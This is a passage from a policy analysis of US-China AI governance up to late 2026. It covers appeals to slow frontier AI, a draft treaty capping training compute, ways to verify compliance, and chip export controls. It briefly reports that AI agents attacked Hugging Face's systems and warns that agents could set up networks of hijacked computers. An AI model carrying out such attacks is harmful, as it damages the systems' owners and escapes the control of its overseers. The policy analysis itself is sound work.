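The United States, under Trump, voted differently on autonomous weapons in 2025 than it had in 2023. The 2025 resolution was mild, asking parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, called for countries to negotiate an instrument. 163 countries supported the call, according to a Red Cross statement in Anews.

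Neither the United States nor China voted for the UN resolution on nuclear command, which urged nuclear-armed countries to keep humans in control of their weapons. The United States had already promised to do this in 2022, and both countries had promised it in Lima. Since both accepted the principle, they probably objected to the UN writing rules for their most secret systems. Abstaining let China withhold its support without opposing the many developing countries that backed the resolution.

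### Why there are principles but no limits

Governments can easily agree to a statement that humans should stay in control, because every large military power believes its own forces already comply. The American armed forces can point to a commander's judgment, while the Chinese armed forces can point to the ability to switch a weapon off. To set a limit, governments would have to choose between these meanings of control, and at least one country would then have to change a weapon.

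The war in Ukraine has strengthened the military case against such a change. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their operators. Jamming can defeat a drone that needs permission to strike, but a drone that can finish the attack alone may still hit its target. An army that insisted on human approval for every strike would therefore lose more drones, and its enemy might not adopt the same rule. Ukraine and Russia are also building systems that connect reconnaissance, data processing and strikes, and UNIAN warns that these may leave people in the loop only formally.

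Experts disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons are already in use. According to IBTimes UK, some told the German news agency DPA that there was no evidence of such lethal weapons in use. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had already appeared in some conflicts. The disagreement is partly over how to define these weapons. The lack of an agreed definition also helps governments that want to delay a treaty, because they can argue that nobody yet knows what it would cover.

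Checking compliance with a limit would be even harder. A drone that needs human approval to attack looks exactly like one that doesn't, and a technician could remove the requirement by changing the software after inspectors left. Investigators could examine the records of a particular attack, but an army at war would be very reluctant to hand them over.

Campaigners want governments to move negotiations out of the CCW and adopt a treaty by majority vote, as governments did with landmines in 1997. That would produce a treaty sooner, but the United States, China and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and several European countries left it after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the three powers might still discourage smaller armies and their suppliers, but have little effect on a clash between American and Chinese forces near Taiwan.

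For that danger, a narrower promise between Washington and Beijing might be more useful than a general one about human control. They could agree, for example, that no uncrewed ship or aircraft will fire on the other side's crewed ones without an order from a person. Neither side could inspect the other's software, but each would notice an attack, and the attacker would have to explain who had ordered it. They could add this promise to the non-binding rules from 2014 that their armed forces already have for encounters at sea and in the air. They would also have to say what they mean by an order, which neither president has done for "human control".

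## Calls to slow frontier AI and how governments answered

Campaigners at the Geneva weapons talks want rules on how armies use AI. Other people, including many who build frontier models, want governments to be able to limit how fast companies develop those models. The first large public appeal came in 2023, and no national government appears to have publicly backed a binding limit since.

### From a pause to a ban

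In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Max Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The letter said developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks "will be manageable", according to the copy at Longterm Wiki. If the laboratories would not pause, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. No laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk signed the letter and started his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

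In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", things no AI system should ever do. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced the appeal at the General Assembly. By early December 2026 there was no sign of such an agreement.

A month after the red lines appeal, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, as researchers use the term. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety. In the institute's own polling, 64 per cent of people agreed and 5 per cent preferred things as they were. But the statement was only a few lines long and contained nothing on how governments would enforce a ban.

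### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, twelve days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. All its signatories worked for frontier AI companies. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Simon Willison, a software developer, later gave the total as 1,324.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Musk's company was conspicuously missing. He also reproduced a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that almost 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared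 with about 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind.

The letter's signatories argued that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. They said competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

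Under the developers' proposal, governments would negotiate how to slow AI development and could decide later whether to do it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that this is not a call for a stop or a pause. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who helped write Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

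Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, thought the letter was far too soft. If engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, someone would close it immediately. He also doubted that "security measures", one of the things the signatories wanted time to develop, could contain a machine that was improving itself. Mowshowitz replied that the letter was deliberately vague so that people who disagreed about the danger could sign it. The vagueness probably did win signatures, but it also left American officials with very little they could accept or reject.

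The next day Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One OpenAI signatory noted that companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could break antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. That is a practical reason to ask the government to get involved.

### Amodei's essay

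On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter he had signed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI was beginning to help build its successors and that the agents' attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved system could do. He warned that within six to 12 months, stronger agents could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger.

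The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, with governments helping where the law prevented this. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

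Only that last step involves negotiating with China, and Amodei attached conditions to it. He wanted to keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models better against theft, and stop rivals from copying a model's abilities by training on its answers. He argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily to follow them.

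| Appeal | What it asks for | What governments would negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training stronger models | Nothing specified; governments would impose a moratorium if companies refused |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Limits on what any AI may do | An international agreement by the end of 2026 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until scientists and the public agree to lift it | Not specified |
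| Employees' letter, July 2026 | The ability to slow down later | Joint work on the tools for doing so |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Slower progress now | Coordination with China, after the democracies have coordinated |

### What a treaty might say

Researchers have drafted treaty texts that diplomats could edit, which none of these appeals offers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team produced a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It aims to stop everyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which the team thinks could take decades.

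Their main limit is on training compute, measured in FLOP.

| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report it beforehand and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of extra training for an existing model | Banned |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times what the draft would allow, and an open model that OpenAI released in 2025 took about five times the limit. Scher and colleagues compare their cap to the 1922 naval treaty that made Britain, the United States and others scrap existing large warships. Their draft is less strict in that companies could keep using models they had already trained.

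The draft also limits who may own chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. A little arithmetic shows why the number is so low. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so at full speed they would need

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

to reach the ban. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed. But the same chips could pass the lower threshold of 10²² in about a week, so someone could carry out a medium-sized training run without approval and without owning enough chips to attract monitoring.

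The United States and China would at first be the only members of an executive council, which would decide by consensus. Either country could veto decisions by the technical body running the system day to day. Other countries could join the treaty, and eventually perhaps the council. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

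Before a medium-sized training run, a company would have to hand over its training code and show inspectors its data, though they could not take any away. Two inspectors, one representing each superpower, would have to be physically present and approve the run in writing. They would check that it used only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could halt the run if the model began to behave worryingly.

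The treaty counts unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it was for. This makes violations easier to establish, because inspectors would mostly have to check numbers against those limits. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, bans work according to its purpose, which is hard to prove.

Countries outside the treaty could not obtain AI chips or the machines for making them. A government that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the project by "other means", which might include sabotage. This is close to the deterrence Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed, except that governments would have agreed beforehand on what was forbidden.

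### Objections to the draft

The draft's most controversial rule is a ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computing power would soon fail without it. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 10²², and developers could train it without permission. The argument is sound if the trend continues. Enforcing the ban would require governments to monitor people as well as machines, although they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

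One worry is that the treaty would help authoritarian governments, because it centralises computing and tracks researchers. The reply is that without a treaty, a handful of people at one company might control superintelligence, which would concentrate power even more dangerously. That may be true, but the argument compares a certain intrusion with a possible danger, so it will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon.

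Some researchers think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues disagree, arguing that the first systems able to do such work may not be trustworthy, and that it would be reckless to stake so much on a plan no company has explained in detail. They also oppose waiting for clearer evidence of danger, because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous. Waiting would also let more chips spread around the world, making them harder for inspectors to trace.

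Waiting has another drawback, which looks more serious after the events of 2026. The draft mainly controls training. It acknowledges that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would also have to control how people run models, which would be far more intrusive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not cause a catastrophe, but they were already trained, so a cap on new training would not have stopped them.

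The draft proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and says there is "not yet political will" for the rest.

### Washington's answer

Trump responded to Amodei's essay within two days. He called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), an Associated Press report. On 26 September, at the end of a week in which he hosted Xi at the White House, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

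Three days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. Each company promises:

- to monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop them from breaking into other systems;
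- to give an internal team the job of checking that this works;
- to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- to have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, a surprising statement for this administration to endorse. For now, nothing in it is enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

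The accord adopts part of Amodei's first step in a weaker form. He wanted evaluators to have permanent, employee-like access. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method, so one company's audit could be much easier to pass than another's. The accord also does not address the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. At the signing, Trump said there would be "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place.

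It also isn't an international agreement. The only government that signed was the American one, and it promised no other government anything.

Trump sounded more relaxed about guardrails in November. He told the APEC meeting that people had to be careful with super intelligence but also "cherish it", according to VOA. But he has never said guardrails could include slowing down.

### Beijing's answer

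China's foreign ministry responded to the essay on 14 September, when a reporter asked about it. "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance," said spokesperson Guo Jiakun, adding that this served nobody's interest and that all parties should work together. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents his remarks as a reply to Amodei's call for curbs on China. In the remarks quoted, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown that applied to everyone.

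Chinese officials still saw risks in AI. The day before, Chen Yixin, a senior security official, had published an essay warning that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure. He accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their lead to hold others back, and he presented that lead as a large part of the danger.

An editorial in the state newspaper Global Times was harsher, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Alberto Romero attributed that phrase to Xi in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but the Associated Press traced it to the editorial. Xi does not seem to have commented publicly on the essay.

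### Did any government back a limit?

American state lawmakers came closest to endorsing a slowdown. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in early September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI said that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But they were asking companies to cooperate, and no state can negotiate with China. At the UN Security Council later that month, France, Britain and China all wanted governments to do more, but none proposed limiting what companies could build.

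### Who would gain from a slowdown

Washington is suspicious because China is close behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If Beijing secretly ignored a slowdown, the United States could therefore lose its lead before anyone noticed.

Beijing fears that a freeze would make the American lead permanent. Amodei's conditions make this fear reasonable, because the United States would keep its best chips from China throughout the slowdown. He included the conditions partly to reassure Americans that China would not gain from a slowdown, but Beijing objects to those same conditions.

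MIRI's draft has nearly the opposite problem. It gives China an equal veto and equal inspectors, and it acknowledges that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead". Those terms answer most of Beijing's complaint, but Washington would be very hard to persuade. China might still ask for something in return, because the strongest existing models would stay in use and more of those are American.

Critics of the companies suspect a commercial motive. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft documents for selling shares to the public, and some readers took the essay for advertising. A company that warns its product may be too powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. Pacing could also protect the leading companies if expensive safety rules kept smaller competitors out. Romero observes that two American companies dominate the frontier. Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign a July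 industry letter defending open models, although the company says it has never sought to ban them.

Amodei anticipated some of this criticism, writing that Anthropic had supported regulation for years despite accusations of hype and of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The better reply is that people have put their own interests at risk. The 267 employees who signed the July letter anonymously were not seeking publicity, and many signatories work for companies that would lose money if progress slowed. Outside evaluators with real access could embarrass Anthropic as easily as its rivals. Still, a company's motives would matter less if someone else wrote and enforced the limits, and so far the companies would administer all the limits on offer themselves.

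### Has any proposal entered official talks?

There is no public evidence that the United States or China has agreed to slow frontier AI. Neither the American and Chinese texts of September 2026 nor the agenda Bessent described in November mentions a pause, a cap on training or a slower pace. Trump's "joint guardrails" could mean almost anything, but he announced them the day after telling APEC that he would not let anyone "stifle" AI.

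Officials may have discussed a slowdown privately. According to Romero, Altman at least tried to interest Trump in one by suggesting that it could win him the Nobel Peace Prize. The employees' request would be the easiest to put on the agenda, since the two governments could study how to slow AI development without promising to do it, though neither has said it will.

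## Why the United States and China have no binding agreement on AI

By early December 2026, the United States and China had signed no binding agreement on AI. Even talks about slowing AI down would still leave them a long way from a treaty. Neither can yet check what the other does with its computers, so each has to worry about cheating. They are also in a dispute over chips, they want to discuss different subjects, and an American president might not get a treaty through the Senate. Some of these obstacles look much easier to remove than others.

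### What inspectors would have to establish

Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody could train a model above a certain size without first agreeing to test it for dangerous abilities. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job into four parts. They would have to establish that:

- companies really used their chips as they said they did;
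- the declared work followed the rules;
- the declared data centres did nothing else on a large scale;
- nobody had a large data centre that inspectors didn't know about.

A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever part the inspectors did worst, so strength in the other three would not help much.

Chip accounting mainly addresses the problem of hidden data centres, and it would start with the few companies that supply AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. Chips already in use are harder to track. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million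 frontier AI chips to an owner, but researchers cataloguing the largest data centres had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of them.

Data-centre inspection is the most familiar method, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now. Inspectors can count the chips, and cameras can show whether anyone moves them. But inspections take a lot of labour, and inspectors can't tell what the chips are computing by looking at them.

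On-chip records would show what the chips had done. A chip would start only with approved software, which would log the code the chip ran and the data it used, then sign the log with a secret key. A related feature lets an inspector test a model without seeing its weights, while the company sees only whether the model passed. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic.

People keep breaking such protections. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component that had a high official rating. An inspector would also have to trust the chip's designer, and Beijing would not trust Nvidia, nor Washington Huawei. If existing chips proved insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

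Devices outside the chips could monitor them, some by sampling the data passing between chips and others by measuring the electricity the chips used. Inspectors could then rerun random pieces of the declared training on computers they trusted and compare the results. If the declared work accounted for only 70 per cent of the electricity, the company would have to explain the rest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world instead of every chip, but does not cover how to find undeclared computers.

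Intelligence gathering needs no new hardware, because governments already have spies and satellites. An agreement could add interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. A secret frontier project could involve hundreds of people, any of whom could reveal it. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and AI systems may soon do much of the engineers' work.

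Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: on-chip records, two kinds of off-chip device, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They think that all six could eventually work, but that a determined government could probably get around the technical ones until engineers make much more progress. Their report is an early working paper, and nobody has tried the full system. Funding for research and trials would reduce the difficulty of verification, and either government could begin without a treaty.

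### A large training run in numbers

An example shows why researchers want to limit training compute. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, but achieves 40 per cent of that in practice.

useful speed of one chip = 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second

useful speed of 100,000 chips = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

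time = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

The chips would need about 100 megawatts of power for nearly five months, which is hard to hide. With only 10,000 chips, the same run would take almost four years. But smaller sites are much harder to find, as Koopmanschap and Barten show, so a limit at this level is less enforceable than it first looks.

| Size of site | Power | What a satellite might see |
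|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s or equivalent | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public study, and spy agencies may do better. But it applies only if nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

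Efficiency gains would move projects towards the bottom of the table. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes, a company could match the example's model in the same 145 days with about 33,000 chips after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find a site that looks like a hospital from above. Baker and colleagues conclude that no such limit can last indefinitely. It could only provide time to prepare defences before dangerous abilities spread.

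Distributed training would let a developer divide the work among many sites. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would have the same total capacity as one site with 100,000, although slow connections between them would waste some of it. Satellites would be of little use in finding the smaller sites, but inspectors who had tracked the chips from the factory would still notice that 100,000 were missing. A hundred sites would also need more staff, who might reveal the project.

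Anyone who stole a model's weights could skip the 145-day training run and use the model on far fewer chips than the several thousand that Baker and colleagues' methods mainly cover. A model with 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up about 4 terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

### When cheating pays

Verification doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to make cheating a bad bet. In an invented example, a government gains 40 points if it cheats without anyone finding out, and loses 60 if the other side detects it. If *p* is the chance of detection, the average result is:

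40 × (1 − *p*) − 60 × *p* = 40 − 100*p*

| Chance of detection | Average result of cheating |
|---|---|
| 20% | Gain of 20 |
| 40% | 0 |
| 60% | Loss of 20 |

A government gains on average from cheating whenever the chance of detection is below 40 per cent. Suppose inspectors would spot 90 per cent of false records but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres. The government would build a hidden data centre and gain 10 points on average. If a whistleblower programme also had a 30 per cent chance of exposing it, and the two methods failed for unrelated reasons, the chance of detection would rise to 51 per cent and the government would lose on average by cheating. This argument for combining several imperfect methods fails if one security service can both hide the building and silence the staff.

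The answer also depends on how much leaders think AI is worth. If a secret lead were worth 240 points instead of 40, a country would gain by cheating unless the chance of detection was above 80 per cent. Trump told the UN that whoever wins AI "wins", and a leader who believes that will want much stronger proof of compliance than one who sees AI as an ordinary industry. Someone must also impose the 60-point penalty, and either country would hurt itself by cutting off trade with the other, since they are the world's two largest economies.

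The international relations scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal secrets that help the other side. An American inspector who could confirm what a Chinese data centre was doing might also learn how to break into it.

The race also makes both countries reluctant to make a binding agreement, as Chris McGuire argued. China believes it can erase the American lead, and The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026) reports that China's best models are closing the gap. A government might accept a limit to restrain the leader if it felt hopelessly behind, or offer concessions if it felt permanently ahead, but neither country sees itself in either position now.

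A shared scare could lead the United States and China to a binding agreement. Baker and colleagues point out that rivals cooperated quickly after the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. But waiting for a disaster is a poor policy. The governments could start with rules that weaken neither side's position, such as testing models before release, because a country gains much less by secretly skipping a test than by secretly training a stronger model.

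### The fight over chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, but its policy has not been consistent. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 is much better than the chips Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell in China. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case.

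Chinese companies had also been renting chips in data centres outside China, and on 16 November 2026 the department restricted this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or with Chinese parent companies. The same applies to companies from other countries on an American restricted list. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if a data centre starts renting them to such a company.

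The threshold is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speeds in the example above, 750 chips would take more than 50 years to finish the large training run, so the rule affects companies far from the frontier. It exempts systems that recommend products and videos. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials fear dealers there will pass them on to China.

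The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures, saying the rule contradicted understandings between the two leaders (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

The governments are also arguing about copied models. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting knowledge from American models "at an industrial scale". The method is distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This can transfer some of the strong model's ability without anyone stealing its weights.

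China called the accusation groundless and described distillation as a "common practice" that American companies might also be using on Chinese models. Both governments have a point. Developers everywhere distil models, usually their own, but American companies object to competitors doing it against their terms of use. Distillation also complicates any limit on training computation, because a developer could stay under the limit and still acquire abilities that another developer had used far more computation to create.

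In October China published its own draft export restrictions, covering 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The draft could restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The commerce ministry used Xi's phrase to justify the restrictions, saying one aim was to keep AI "under human control". A month later, Washington's chip rule removed a Biden-era control on exporting model weights, which the US government had never enforced.

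### Do export controls prevent an agreement?

The Chinese government believes the United States cannot hold China back and ask it to cooperate at the same time. The Geneva talks support this view, since the Americans themselves complained that the Chinese delegation soon turned the discussion to export controls. But the controls have not stopped the two governments from meeting. The day after the copying accusation, China threatened to retaliate but said it was still willing to talk, and the governments held the first session of their new dialogue 11 days later.

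China's reaction to the November rule was also restrained. About a week later, Beijing extended its pause on export restrictions for gallium, germanium and other materials that American chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The previous pause had lasted a year, but this one ends on 27 January 2027. China seems to have kept the talks going while making it easier to retaliate soon.

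The American argument is that export controls on chips give the United States something to bargain with, and they could, because Chinese companies badly want the chips. But in 2024 an American official said technology protection was not up for negotiation, and there is no public sign that the United States has since offered chips in return for a promise about AI safety. The H200 decision shows that Trump will trade access to chips for money. The controls will provide less bargaining power as China makes better chips.

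Some Americans defend the controls as a safety measure in themselves, because they limit how many groups can carry out the largest training runs. The controls may also help inspectors, since the November rule requires exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that checks on exported chips could test methods for a later international agreement. Guided video tours of data centres are already fairly well established, but auditing how much capacity a cloud company sells to each customer is new.

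Export controls can also make it harder to count chips. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) mentions reports that American officials ignored the smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Smuggled chips are not recorded honestly, and their owners have strong reasons to spread them among small sites. If the two governments agreed to count their chips, Beijing would have to admit that it had smuggled ones.

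The evidence so far suggests that the export controls leave less room for a serious agreement, as the Chinese argue, but do not make talks impossible. Washington could help with both chip access and verification by licensing more chips for Chinese data centres that let inspectors monitor the chips' use, as Baker and colleagues suggest for exports in general. China would need assurance that the monitoring equipment could not be used to spy on its companies or switch off the chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any.

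Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* that separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere for talks on AI. The governments instead put the AI dialogue under their trade negotiations.

### Who could keep an American promise?

A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate if all 100 senators take part, so it needs support from both parties. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, three years after President Clinton signed it. China also signed it and has never ratified it. An AI treaty would be harder still to approve, because members of both parties want tighter chip controls and would ask why the United States was making promises to China while trying to restrain it.

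The routes that avoid the Senate are better suited to narrow subjects than broad ones, and a political commitment might not outlast Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. AI policy has already changed quickly from one president to the next. Biden's government published worldwide chip controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. Trump's government never enforced the rule and formally cancelled it in November 2026.

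Parts of the current administration also disagree with each other. When the Commerce Department published its chip rule, it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as evidence of a split over whether to issue the rule. The Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover selling remote computing power, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably be unsure which department's promises would last.

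Both countries can also point to promises that the other broke or abandoned. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. That year Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran that it had negotiated alongside China and four other powers, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying.

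No agreement can remove this distrust, but one can be designed to rely less on trust. The two governments could take small steps in turn, each stopping if the other did. Congress could put some duties into law, such as requiring companies to report accidents, so that a new president could not drop them alone. Consulting senators privately during the negotiations would also help, though it would make secrets harder to keep.

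### Two different agendas

The United States mainly wants to discuss loss of control over AI and its misuse by dangerous people. Scott Bessent has suggested talks on AI agents that nobody can control and on keeping cyber and biological weapons from non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In the same report, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry calls the dialogue a route to "AI for good and for all" and wants the United Nations to have a central role.

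In Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry instead presents the dialogue as a product of the trade talks. Beijing therefore has its own divisions, or at least describes the dialogue differently to different audiences.

The two agendas lead to different agreements. Governments would restrict who can obtain strong models to keep them from terrorists, but they would share models more widely to help developing countries, as Chinese companies do by releasing open models. The United States has also rejected UN governance of AI, so it could hardly sign a text that gives the UN the main role.

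China's draft export restrictions suggest that this conflict may be narrowing. If China begins to restrict its most capable models, it will have to decide which abilities are too dangerous to share, which is close to what the United States wants to discuss. The two governments could agree on precautions for those models without settling their other issues. China could report the agreement to the UN without requiring the United States to accept a UN body's authority.

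### Rivals that did bind themselves

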